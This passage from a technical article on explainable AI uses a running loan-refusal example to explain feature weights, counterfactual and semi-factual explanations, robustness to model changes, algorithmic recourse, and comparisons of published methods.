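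The same $40,000 therefore counts towards refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. Both are correct, because the income is low compared with the incomes above it and high compared with those below. A chart that showed only "income: +0.15" would leave out the condition needed to interpret the weight.

### Factual and alternative rules from the same inputs

The software's documentation, Calibrated Explanations' *Explanation Structures*, describes factual rules as explaining "what is" and alternative rules as exploring "what if". Both come from the same changed inputs. A factual rule averages the new probabilities, whereas alternative rules report them separately, each with a condition that the instance violates. For income at the four recorded levels, the rules are:

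| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Income is $40,000 | Weight of +0.03 |
| Alternative | Income is $46,000 | Probability of 0.451 |
| Alternative | Income is $42,000 | Probability of 0.551 |
| Alternative | Income is $35,000 | Probability of 0.712 |

The alternative rules show that the probability moves in opposite directions, which we cannot see from the weight. With a threshold of 0.5, one rule is counterfactual, one is semi-factual and one is super-factual. We cannot recover the three probabilities from the weight, because many other sets of three have the same average.

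Factual and alternative rules can have different cut-offs for the same numeric feature. In an example from Löfström and colleagues, a patient has a calibrated probability of diabetes of about 0.6. The factual rule "glucose above 106.5" has a weight of 0.11, so breaking the condition would lower the probability to about 0.49 on average. But according to one of the alternative rules, a glucose level below 152.5 may be enough to change the prediction. A reader who thought the prediction switched at 106.5 would greatly overestimate how far glucose has to fall.

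Changing one feature at a time can also miss joint effects. For example, a bank might accept anyone with either a guarantor or a large deposit. If an applicant has both, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero, although the applicant would have been turned away with neither. Calibrated Explanations can combine conditions into joint rules to deal with such cases. But to keep the number of combinations manageable, Löfström and colleagues combine only the most important single rules, so two features with weights of zero might be left out.

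### A weight describes the model

All these calculations also describe the model and not the world, because they take the model as given. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from a data set on the risk of reoffending. The factual rule is that the model predicts a high risk for African-American defendants aged 39 or under with a previous offence. One of the counterfactual rules is that it would predict a lower risk if the defendant were white. A judge could learn from these rules that the model may be biased against black defendants, but they are not evidence that race causes anyone to reoffend.

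Two models can even make identical predictions with different weights. Suppose the bank entered income twice, as annual salary and as monthly pay, and split the effect equally between them. Every real applicant would get the same probability as before. But the method changes one feature at a time, so it would pair an annual salary of $46,000 with the monthly pay of somebody earning $40,000. The log-odds would fall by 0.30 instead of 0.60, and the probability would be 0.526 instead of 0.451.

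Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because a feature may help to predict an outcome without causing it. Features that are only correlated, such as income and rent, cause a milder form of the same problem, because the method may test combinations that rarely occur. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* lists correlated features among the known problems of Shapley values, along with misleading importance for some kinds of model and a strong dependence on how the value of a group of features is defined.

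### How far the contributions can be trusted

A common way to test a list of contributions is to delete the top features and measure how much the prediction changes. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), deleting the five features that SHAP ranked highest moved the predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. The average was 16.3 points for the top five from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around the instance. Both rankings therefore identify features that the models use. Yet deleting SHAP's top five usually didn't change the decision, reversing only 22.5% of the predictions.

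*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares ways of finding the words that drive a model's decisions about a text. Methods that removed words in many combinations, including LIME and a version of SHAP, consistently did better than removing one word at a time. This is some evidence against the one-at-a-time approach of Calibrated Explanations, although words in a sentence probably depend on each other more than income and debt do.

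The direction of an effect may be harder to get right than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by altering each feature and measuring the result. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated modestly with the measured effects, at about 0.26, but there was no significant correlation for direction. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt most needs to know the direction. However, the internal features of a language model are very different from the inputs of a credit model, where the direction is often easy to check by changing the input.

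Weights can also change when the bank retrains its model. Löfström and colleagues repeated their method 30 times on each of 25 data sets. With the same model and calibration data, the weights were practically identical. When both were new each time, the variance of the most influential feature's weight averaged 0.012 to 0.015, depending on the type of model. They call the method fairly robust because the models' own probabilities varied about as much. But a variance of 0.015 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.12, which is larger than the weight of 0.11 for glucose in the diabetes example.

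## What does a counterfactual explanation say?

Philosophers puzzled over counterfactual sentences, such as "if you had earned $5,000 more, you would have got the loan", long before anyone applied them to algorithms. In "The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals" (1947), Nelson Goodman discusses a piece of butter that nobody heated. Classical logic treats an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so "if someone had heated this butter to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if someone had heated this butter to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true. By the same logic, any statement about what would have happened if a refused loan applicant had earned more is also true.

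The best-known solution, from David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973), compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world where both happen is more similar to ours than any world where A happens without C. A world where butter withstands the heat would differ more from ours than one where it melts, so only the first sentence about the butter is true.

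Lewis didn't assume that there is always a closest world, and a small change to the loan example shows why. The bank approves a loan at exactly 0.500, so $4,050 is the smallest sufficient rise in income. If the bank refused at exactly 0.500 instead, any rise above $4,050 would be enough, so there would be no smallest sufficient rise.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea of a "closest possible world" to automated decisions. They replaced the world with a list of feature values, and closeness with a numerical distance between two lists. Lewis starts from a supposition, such as a higher income, and asks what would have followed. Wachter and colleagues instead start from the outcome the applicant wanted and look for the nearest supposition that leads to it. Their definition keeps every other feature constant,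 whereas in Lewis's nearest world a higher income might have brought other changes, such as a smaller debt.

### Searching for the nearest alternative

Wachter and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the original instance, *x′* is the alternative, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for it and *y′* is the target output. The squared term grows as the output moves away from the target, and *d* grows as the alternative moves away from the original. The weight λ sets how much the distance from the target counts relative to the size of the change. In practice, the search starts with a small λ, finds the best *x′*, and repeats with a larger λ until the output is close enough to the target.

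Suppose the bank sets the target at 0.5, lets only income change and measures distance in thousands of dollars. The search then gives:

| λ | Extra income | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | $3,250 | 0.520 |
| 10,000 | $3,970 | 0.502 |

At a λ of 100, any change would add more distance than it takes off the penalty for missing the target, so the search changes nothing. Larger values of λ bring the applicant closer to 0.5 but never all the way, because very near the target the penalty is so small that a slightly smaller change is always better. All three applicants in the table would still be refused, so a target of exactly 0.5 produces semi-factuals. With a target of 0.49 and a large enough λ, the search ends close to $4,450, which reverses the decision. Wachter and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked for changes that would give women in a diabetes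 data set a risk score of 0.5, and got alternatives with a score of 0.51.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) requires the search to reach the desired class, which removes the problem. The search then gives $4,050 for our applicant and needs no target probability. The paper reports that the 2017 approach is still extremely popular for models such as neural networks, where a program can calculate how a small change in the input affects the output. Most methods do not guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest one, which is computationally hard to find for many types of model.

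### The distance measure decides which is nearest

Whether $4,050 more income or $8,100 less debt is the nearer route to the threshold depends on the distance measure. (Without rounding the log-odds to 0.405, the figures are about $4,055 and $8,110.) Three reasonable measures give three different nearest counterfactuals:

| Distance measure | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes in dollars | $4,050 more income |
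| Straight-line distance in dollars | $3,240 more income and $1,620 less debt |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's spread | $8,100 less debt |

When distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature that has the most effect per unit of distance. Straight-line distance squares each change before adding them, so one large change adds more distance than two moderate ones, and the nearest counterfactual changes both features.

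The last row uses the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If this is $5,000 for income and $12,000 for debt, the rise in income has a distance of 4,050 / 5,000 = 0.81 and the fall in debt 8,100 / 12,000 = 0.675. Debt varies more between applicants, so a given change in debt counts as smaller than the same change in income, though it may be no easier for this applicant to make.

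A poor choice of distance measure can give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade-point average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. When they used straight-line distance without adjusting for the spread of each variable, one student's grade-point average would have had to change from 3.7 to −1.6, and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. The recommended measure left all the grade-point averages alone and changed the exam scores.

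For the two black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to reach a different result.

### What else people ask of a counterfactual

Researchers usually want a counterfactual to change few features, since a short statement is easier to understand. Summing the changes, as the recommended measure does, tends to produce such counterfactuals. A method can also count the changed features directly, but then raising income by $4,050 counts the same as raising it by $20,000, so the method still needs a distance to choose between them.

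The changed instance should also be plausible. A neural network can assign an image a different class after a change too small for people to notice. Wachter and colleagues point out that such altered images tend to lie slightly outside the range of real ones. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) address this by training a second model, called a normalizing flow, to estimate how common each combination of feature values is in the data. Their search penalises any alternative that is less typical than the median training case. For a loan applicant, this could rule out a very high income combined with an unusually large debt.

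A counterfactual that requires people to become younger is useless to them, however plausible a younger applicant would be. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an early solution by Ustun and colleagues (2019), which searches only among permitted changes and excludes a lower age or a different gender. The permitted changes can also differ from person to person, which is the subject of *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026). For an applicant on a fixed salary, the search would keep income unchanged and return the $8,100 reduction in debt.

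The bank can also allow for what it doesn't know about the applicant by offering several counterfactuals. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suggested starting the search from several random points and keeping the different answers. This works for a neural network whose objective has many local minima. The loan model's objective has only one, so every search would end at the same answer. The bank would do better to search once for each feature, which lets the applicant choose between more income and less debt.

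### Necessary and sufficient counterfactuals

Even with all these requirements, "if you had earned $6,000 more, you would have got the loan" is a statement about one applicant. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that counterfactuals can be stronger claims than this. They start from nine formal properties that an explanation method might have, prove which are compatible, and derive five types of counterfactual.

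Their example is a model that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on any hot day. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. The table uses the case of a mild day and a friend who likes climbing, where the model chooses the mountains, for every type except the global necessary one, because no single condition holds for every trip to the mountains.

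| Type | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | "If it had not been hot" (for a trip to the beach) | The model never chooses the beach without heat |
| Local necessary | "If it had not been mild" | Any other temperature changes this decision |
| Global sufficient | "If it had been freezing and the friend liked climbing" | The model never chooses the mountains in these conditions |
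| Local sufficient, sceptical | "If it had been hot" | As above, using only values that differ from the actual ones |
| Local sufficient, credulous | "If it had been freezing" | This decision changes, but others might not |

The last example is the weakest because a friend who likes skiing still goes to the mountains on a freezing day. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce counterfactuals of this credulous type, including those that look for the nearest alternative and those that accept any alternative within a fixed distance.

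The loan example belongs there too. An income of $46,000 would get our applicant the loan, but someone with the same income and a debt of $40,000 would have a 0.691 probability of refusal. If no applicant owed more than $60,000, an income of $65,000 would be enough for everyone. That is a stronger statement about the bank's rule, but our applicant would have to earn $25,000 more to meet it, instead of $4,050 more. The applicant has no local necessary counterfactual, because some other incomes and debts would also have led to refusal.

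Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary counterfactuals, where they exist, seem to suit people better, because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this on earlier cognitive science research and do not test it on users.

### The price of a safer counterfactual

A nearest counterfactual lies just past the threshold, so a small change can reverse the decision. With $4,100 more income, our applicant has a 0.499 probability of refusal and gets the loan. If the bank then retrains its model and everyone's log-odds of refusal rise by 0.02, the probability becomes 0.504 and the bank refuses again. The bank also refuses if the applicant's income turns out to be $200 lower than planned.

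The decision alone gives no warning of this. With the probability, the bank can look for an alternative that is further past the threshold:

| Probability of refusal | Distance past the threshold | Extra income needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | $4,050 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | $6,060 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | $8,100 |

An applicant who aims to earn $6,060 more would still get the loan if everyone's log-odds rose by 0.20, or if the applicant fell $2,000 short of that goal. But $6,060 is 50% more than the minimum increase needed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes another approach, which computes a region of valid counterfactuals so that the person doesn't have to hit one exact point.

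Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use the probability in two ways. They work with models that have a distribution over their parameters, which amounts to having many slightly different versions of one model. A counterfactual must have an average probability of at least 1 − δ for the desired class, and its probability must vary little between the versions. After an update, the new probability cannot be lower than

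(1 − δ) − 2√(½D)

where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the distribution over the parameters has moved. In one test on breast cancer data, a counterfactual had a probability of 0.9977 before the update, and *D* was 0.00033. Starting from 0.9977, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.9720, and the actual new probability was 0.9981. The guarantee weakens quickly with larger updates. If δ is 0.05 and *D* is 0.1, the limit is about 0.50. Nor can the bank work out *D* when it gives the explanation, because the update hasn't happened yet.

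In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested how often counterfactuals from eight methods fail on neural networks that have been changed in eight ways, such as by retraining on resampled data or using a different architecture. They created 1,000 changed networks for each of four data sets. The table compares the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues with RobX, a method designed for robustness. RobX makes many small random changes to a candidate counterfactual and checks that the probability of the desired class stays high and steady.

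| Data | Wachter: still valid | Wachter: distance | RobX: still valid | RobX: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 67.8% | 1.157 | 99.9% | 1.917 |
| Diabetes | 58.6% | 0.447 | 100.0% | 1.358 |
| Wine quality | 60.2% | 0.306 | 99.9% | 0.802 |
| HELOC (home credit) | 52.1% | 0.435 | 100.0% | 0.959 |

On average, each of the eight kinds of change altered at most about 5% of the networks' decisions on ordinary test cases. Yet they undid between a third and a half of the Wachter counterfactuals, as we would expect if those lie close to the threshold. RobX avoided nearly all such failures, but its counterfactuals were 1.7 to 3 times as far from the original instance.

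Distance alone doesn't ensure robustness. One simple method in the comparison picks the nearest training case with the desired prediction. It moved people about as far as the robust methods did, but on three of the data sets its counterfactuals were 12 to 18 percentage points less likely to remain valid. The kind of model change also matters. A method that guarantees robustness to small adjustments of a network's parameters kept 94% of its breast cancer counterfactuals valid under such adjustments, but only 11% when Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained the network from a different random start.

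RobX's near-perfect results also depend on how strict its settings are. Kostrzewa and colleagues tested it with logistic regression on HELOC, and only 43% of its counterfactuals survived retraining at the least strict setting. Almost all survived at the strictest setting, but they were more than three times as far from the original instances. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute RobX's weaker results partly to the model's poor calibration, since RobX relies on the model's probabilities.

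Their own method depends less on any single model. It trains 40 versions of the model on resampled data, averages their probabilities and requires the average for the desired class to reach a chosen level. On HELOC with a neural network, raising that level from 0.7 to 0.9 increased survival from 92.9% to 97.7% in their harder test, but made the required change 48% larger. Someone who can easily reapply might reasonably prefer the smaller change.

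### From explanation to advice

An applicant who hears "if you had earned $4,050 more, you would have got the loan" is likely to take it as advice. The statement assumes that the applicant's debt stays the same, but in practice a change in income often leads to a change in debt. If the applicant borrows an extra $500 for every extra $1,000 of income, perhaps for a better car, they need $5,400 more income to get the loan. If they instead use half of the extra income to pay off debt, $3,240 is enough. And if every extra $1,000 of income leads to $2,000 of extra debt, the two effects cancel and no pay rise will get them the loan.

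Research on algorithmic recourse, the study of how people can reverse unfavourable automated decisions, deals with this problem. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a bank that lends if a person's salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. Somebody who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank is $25,000 short, so the counterfactual is a salary of $100,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to get the loan. The raise in the counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

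A counterfactual explanation can also understate the change a person needs. In an example from *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026), the bank looks at the gap between income and spending. A person who spends a fraction α of any extra income needs a rise in income equal to the apparent shortfall divided by 1 − α. Someone who spends half of the extra income needs a rise of twice the shortfall, and no rise is large enough for someone who spends it all.

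Karimi and colleagues prove that changing just the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others. They propose using a causal model to work out the consequences of actions, then searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest alternative. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) compares the difference to looking for a mountain refuge, where the nearest one in a straight line may not be the one that a walker with a map can reach soonest.

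Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent, partly because counterfactuals can be used to check for mistakes in the data. If the bank had recorded the applicant's income as $4,050 too low, correcting the record would leave the debt unchanged, so the simple calculation would be right. They also argued that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* similarly treats counterfactuals without a causal model as mainly useful for auditing and debugging.

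Causal models are difficult to build because the same data can fit several of them. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) describe a mortgage applicant whose savings might reduce their debt, or whose debt might prevent them from saving. The easiest action under either assumption fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt works in either case but takes slightly more effort.

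With more features, there may be no action that works under every candidate model. In a simulation with 20 features, Li and colleagues could recommend an action to 341 of 1,000 people when it had to work under all the candidates, and 251 of those actions actually worked. A looser requirement raised the number of recommendations to 436, but only 184 of them worked, so the success rate fell from 74% to 42%.

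Even a correct causal model can't guarantee that a person who applies again will succeed, because they may have changed in ways the bank doesn't record. Plečko and colleagues compare this to a student who retakes a failed exam after attending office hours. The student's ability is probably much the same, but their sleep and stress may be different. It is therefore more honest to tell the applicant how likely they are to succeed than to promise success.

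A recommended change may not make somebody a better borrower. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, which does not improve a person's ability to repay. If many applicants follow such advice, the model's predictions become less accurate. The bank then has to retrain the model, and the same advice may stop working for later applicants.

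## What does a semi-factual explanation say?

A semi-factual explanation for our loan applicant might be that the bank would have refused the loan even if the applicant had earned $4,000 more. Goodman, who wrote about the unheated butter, called sentences of this kind semifactuals. In a semifactual, the "if" part is false and the "then" part is true. In our example, the applicant did not earn $4,000 more, and the bank did refuse the loan. In an ordinary counterfactual, both parts are false.

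Goodman's example is a match that nobody scratched and that did not light. Someone might say that even if you had scratched it, it still wouldn't have lit, perhaps because it was wet. The speaker is denying the opposite counterfactual, that the match would have lit if you had scratched it, and doesn't mean that scratching keeps matches from lighting. Similarly, the bank is claiming only that $4,000 more income would not have prevented the refusal, not that a higher income leads to refusal. Aryal and Keane want semi-factuals to be surprising because there is little point in denying something that nobody believed.

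### Two messages in one sentence

An "even if" sentence doesn't explain why the change would have made no difference. The changed feature may have nothing to do with the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy breaks a window with a rock while Billy ties his shoes, and the window would have broken even if Billy had left them untied. Gundersen calls such sentences "irrelevant semifactuals". Alternatively, the feature may matter, but the change is too small to reverse the decision.

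The loan model uses income and debt but ignores age, so the bank could truthfully make all three of these statements:

| Statement | Probability before | Probability after | Extra income still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To our applicant: "even if you had been ten years older" | 0.600 | 0.600 | $4,050 |
| To somebody at 0.953: "even if you had earned $4,000 more" | 0.953 | 0.931 | $26,000 |
| To our applicant: "even if you had earned $4,000 more" | 0.600 | 0.501 | $50 |

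Age is irrelevant, and the applicant at 0.953 is a long way from acceptance. But neither message is right for our applicant, whose income matters a great deal and who would need only another $50 to be accepted. If they conclude that income hardly matters, or that they are a long way from acceptance, they might not reapply after a pay rise that would have been enough.

Researchers often design semi-factuals to convince people of the first message, that a feature is less important than it seemed, according to Aryal and Keane in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*. For example, if the bank would have refused its customer even $10,000, the size of the loan is probably not the main obstacle. Psychological experiments have found that people read "even if" sentences this way.

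The second message can be just as persuasive. Kenny and Keane say semi-factuals can make a prediction seem incontestable, which they consider a strength when the aim is to convince people that a classifier is right. Kenny and Huang worry that a refused applicant will feel helpless. In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane say a semi-factual should not mislead. Among other things, the changed feature should not stand in for a different one, and the claim should still hold after small changes. The $4,000 statement does not meet the second condition, since another $50 would make it false.

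### Finding a past case near the boundary

The earliest methods looked for a past case that is a stronger precedent than the most similar one. According to the 2023 survey, Doyle and colleagues proposed this in 2004 for medical decisions, such as whether to send a patient home. Their method scored each difference between two patients by how convincing it was, and chose the case with the highest total. People had to write the scores by hand for every feature and class, and the researchers had to revise them halfway through one of their user studies.

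Cummins and Bridge's KLEOR methods (2006) avoid hand-written scores by using a counterfactual as a guide. They first find the "nearest unlike neighbour" (NUN), the most similar past case with a different outcome. The simplest version, Sim-Miss, then chooses the case most similar to the NUN among those with the same outcome as the person's own:

SF = arg max Sim(x, NUN), over past cases x with the original outcome

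The other two versions try to ensure that the chosen case lies between the person and the NUN. Suppose our applicant's NUN is an accepted customer who earned $45,000 and owed $20,000, and that the bank has refused two other customers:

| Refused customer | Income | Debt | Probability of refusal | Distance from applicant | Distance from NUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $46,000 | $24,000 | 0.501 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
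| B | $41,000 | $18,000 | 0.551 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Distances are straight-line distances in thousands of dollars. Sim-Miss chooses A, who is closer to the NUN. The second version, Global-Sim, requires the chosen case to be closer to the applicant than the NUN is. The NUN is 5.0 from the applicant, which rules out A, so Global-Sim chooses B. The third, Attr-Sim, makes that comparison separately for each feature and chooses the case that passes on more features, which is again B.

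An explanation based on Customer A would be confusing. "Even if you had earned $6,000 more and owed $4,000 more, we would have refused you" combines a change that improves the applicant's chances and one that hurts them, so the reader can't tell how much either matters.

In 2009, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham proposed the Local-Region method, which fits a logistic regression to the past cases around the person, then picks the neighbour with the same outcome whose probability is closest to the boundary. It does this without singling out a counterfactual. In our example, it would also choose A, at 0.501. Users in their study found these explanations more satisfying and were more confident in them than in ordinary nearest neighbours.

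Aryal and Keane added a simple method of their own in 2023, called Most Distant Neighbour (MDN). It gives each past case with the same outcome the score

score = (unchanged features / all features) + (change in the key feature / largest available change in it)

and repeats this with each feature in turn as the key feature. A high score goes to somebody who resembles the applicant in most ways but differs greatly in one. MDN searches both above and below the applicant's own value. It could therefore return a refused customer with a far lower income, which would be a super-factual in the threshold scheme.

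### Generating an alternative that stops short

Past cases are realistic, but there may be none in a useful place. Kenny and Keane's method, PIECE, generates a new instance instead. They designed it for image classifiers, and it works in four steps:

1. Choose the class that the image could most easily have been given instead.
2. Find the internal features of the image that are "exceptional" for that class, meaning that their values have a probability below 5% there.
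3. Replace these values with the ones expected in the other class, starting with the least probable, as long as each change moves the prediction towards that class.
4. Stop just before the prediction changes, and use a second neural network to draw the result.

Without the early stop, which keeps the predicted class from changing, the method produces a counterfactual. In one of Kenny and Keane's semi-factuals, a handwritten 9 has such an open loop that it looks more like a 4, but the classifier still labels it a 9.

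Suppose that we applied the same idea to our applicant, and that accepted customers typically earned $52,000 and owed $12,000. If the applicant's debt were the more exceptional value, PIECE would first lower it to $12,000, which gives a probability of 0.501. Raising the income as well would reverse the refusal, so the semi-factual is "even if you had owed only $12,000". If income were the more exceptional value, raising it to $52,000 would already lead to acceptance, so there would be no semi-factual.

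Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with two other methods on 60 correctly classified images of digits. Each method changed the images as much as it could without changing their classification. PIECE's images differed significantly more from the originals, which counts as better for a semi-factual, but they became less plausible as the changes grew. The comparison was not demanding, because the other two methods were designed to find counterfactuals with the smallest edits they could make.

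Other methods also use a counterfactual as a guide. C2C-VAE, by Zhao and colleagues, compresses the original and a case from the other class into two lists of numbers and moves part of the way from one to the other:

(1 − λ)·f(q) + λ·f(t)

Here *f*(*q*) is the compressed original, *f*(*t*) is the compressed guide, and a small λ keeps the result close to the original. Without compression, a λ of 0.2 would move our applicant a fifth of the way towards the accepted customer who earned $45,000, to an income of $41,000. The formula doesn't ensure that the result keeps the original's class, so a program has to check.

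### The greatest gain for someone already accepted

A semi-factual explanation can give an accepted applicant the good news that the bank would still accept them if their finances were somewhat worse. The typical applicant from earlier earns $50,000, owes $14,000 and has a 0.290 probability of refusal. The bank could say, "even if you worked fewer hours and earned $8,000 less, we would still accept you", because the probability of refusal would rise only to 0.476.

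Kenny and Huang built their method, S-GEN, for such cases. They point out that banks have little reason to volunteer this kind of information, since larger down-payments, for example, reduce the bank's own risk. S-GEN looks for *m* suggestions that maximise

(1/m) · Σ P(aᵢ)G(aᵢ) + γR

where *aᵢ* is one suggested action, *G* is the person's gain from it, *P* is its plausibility, *R* is the average distance between the suggestions, and γ sets how much that variety counts. Because the formula multiplies gain by plausibility, an action can't score well by promising a huge but unrealistic benefit. The suggestions must also be robust, meaning that the bank would still accept people who differ slightly from the suggested alternative.

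Gain depends on what the person wants. Someone who would like more time with their family gains from working fewer hours and has a negative gain from working more. Kenny and Huang say that someone has to define gain by hand for each person. Gain also includes the consequences of an action. If the typical applicant borrowed $500 for every $1,000 of lost income, they could afford to lose only $7,160 a year instead of $8,950. If their debt stayed the same but the bank wanted the suggestion to survive a further $1,000 drop in income, the limit would be $7,950.

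In their experiments, however, Kenny and Huang measured gain simply as the distance between the person and the alternative, using only changes that a person could make. On two credit data sets and one on breast cancer, S-GEN beat adapted versions of PIECE, DiCE (a popular counterfactual method) and Artelt and Hammer's method for reject options. It had the best gain, plausibility, robustness and variety whether it gave one suggestion or ten. In two further tests with causal models, 87% of its suggestions were robust, compared with 54% and 7% for two methods adapted from research on recourse. Accounting for causal effects raised its average gain on one data set from 0.055 to 0.063.

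They also ran what they describe as the first user test in XAI to compare semi-factuals directly with counterfactuals. Fifteen people in the United States read about three accepted and three refused loans, and rated the usefulness of both types of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Semi-factual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loan accepted | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Loan refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The result makes sense, because in each row the preferred explanation is the one that describes something the customer might want. For an accepted customer, the semi-factual describes a better deal, while the counterfactual describes how to lose the loan. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of useful content than about the effect of the words "even if". It also measured only how useful people thought the explanations were. Aryal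 and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, write that the few user studies of semi-factuals, including this one, have design flaws, but don't say what they are.

### Comparing the methods

In their 2023 survey, Aryal and Keane benchmarked five methods: the three KLEOR versions, Local-Region and MDN. They looked for a semi-factual for every case in seven data sets, which covered subjects such as credit, income and diabetes and had between 392 and 39,239 cases each. They scored the results on six measures: two kinds of distance from the original, closeness to the rest of the class, closeness to the NUN, the number of changed features, and MDN's own score.

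MDN ranked first on both measures of distance from the original and on its own score, with Local-Region a close second. The KLEOR methods, which search for cases near the NUN, did better on closeness to it. But MDN changed too many features. On three of the data sets, all its semi-factuals differed from the original in more than three features, which makes the "even if" sentence long.

To test whether a counterfactual guide helps, the 2024 paper compares four methods that use one with four that don't, on the same seven data sets. This time MDN had a revised score that gives more weight to unchanged features. The table shows the results for Lending Club, a data set of personal loans, on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher scores are better for distance, robustness and sparsity (changing few features), and lower scores are better for the other two.

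| Method | Guide? | Distance | Distance to nearest real case | Confusability | Robustness | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDN | No | 0.285 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.35 |
| Local-Region | No | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.688 | 0.942 | 0.17 |
| Artelt and Hammer | No | 0.035 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| S-GEN | No | 0.230 | 0.038 | 0.910 | 0.626 | 0.21 |
| C2C-VAE | Yes | 0.361 | 0.024 | 0.869 | 1 | 0.13 |
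| DiCE | Yes | 0.498 | 0.228 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.70 |
| KLEOR (Attr-Sim) | Yes | 0.151 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.26 |
| PIECE | Yes | 0.135 | 0.046 | 0.978 | 0.939 | 0.96 |

No method does well on every measure. Artelt and Hammer's method is robust and changes few features, but its semi-factuals stay very close to the original case. DiCE's are the farthest from the original and the least realistic. MDN had the best average rank over all data sets and measures, followed by C2C-VAE and Local-Region, and methods with and without a counterfactual guide alternated in the ranking. Aryal and Keane conclude that a counterfactual guide is not what makes a semi-factual good. With or without a guide, methods that choose real cases gave more plausible results than those that generate new ones.

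The two benchmarks also use different criteria for a good semi-factual. In 2023, a semi-factual scored better when it was close to the NUN, and so to the boundary. In 2024, the "confusability" measure penalised semi-factuals that could be mistaken for members of the other class. An applicant at 0.501 would tend to do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The choice between them depends on what the explanation is meant to show. An alternative near the boundary shows how far the feature can change before the predicted class does, while one deep inside the class is better evidence that the changed feature doesn't matter much.

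### Naming the feature that holds the decision in place

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* adds a reason to make the message clearer. In its example, Mark, whose loan was approved, learns that he could have borrowed $65,000 instead of $20,000. He might wonder why, since the bank has just refused his friend Mary $70,000. The more informative version adds that he has a fair credit score; Mary's is much lower. The loan amount is the key feature that changes, and the credit score is the "hidden" feature that keeps the decision the same.

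Aryal and Keane find the hidden feature by following the path from the original to the semi-factual. As Mark's loan grows from $20,000 to $65,000, its contribution to acceptance falls, while the contribution of his credit score rises even though the score stays at 550. They call this a seesaw pattern. They first checked about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from eight existing methods and found the pattern in 89%.

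Their method, ISF, then looks for it deliberately:

1. Pick a key feature and search for same-class alternatives that fit the definition given earlier, with a large change in that feature and small changes in the others.
2. Discard implausible alternatives, meaning those for which the logarithm of the estimated probability density is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its average in the data.
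3. Create ten steps between the original and each alternative, and use SHAP to calculate every feature's own contribution at each step, without its interactions with other features.
4. Measure each contribution's trend with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The key feature's trend must be below −0.3.
5. Choose the alternative in which the key feature weakens most consistently, and name the other feature with the strongest upward trend as the hidden one.
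6. Repeat the search with every feature as the key feature, and report the best result.

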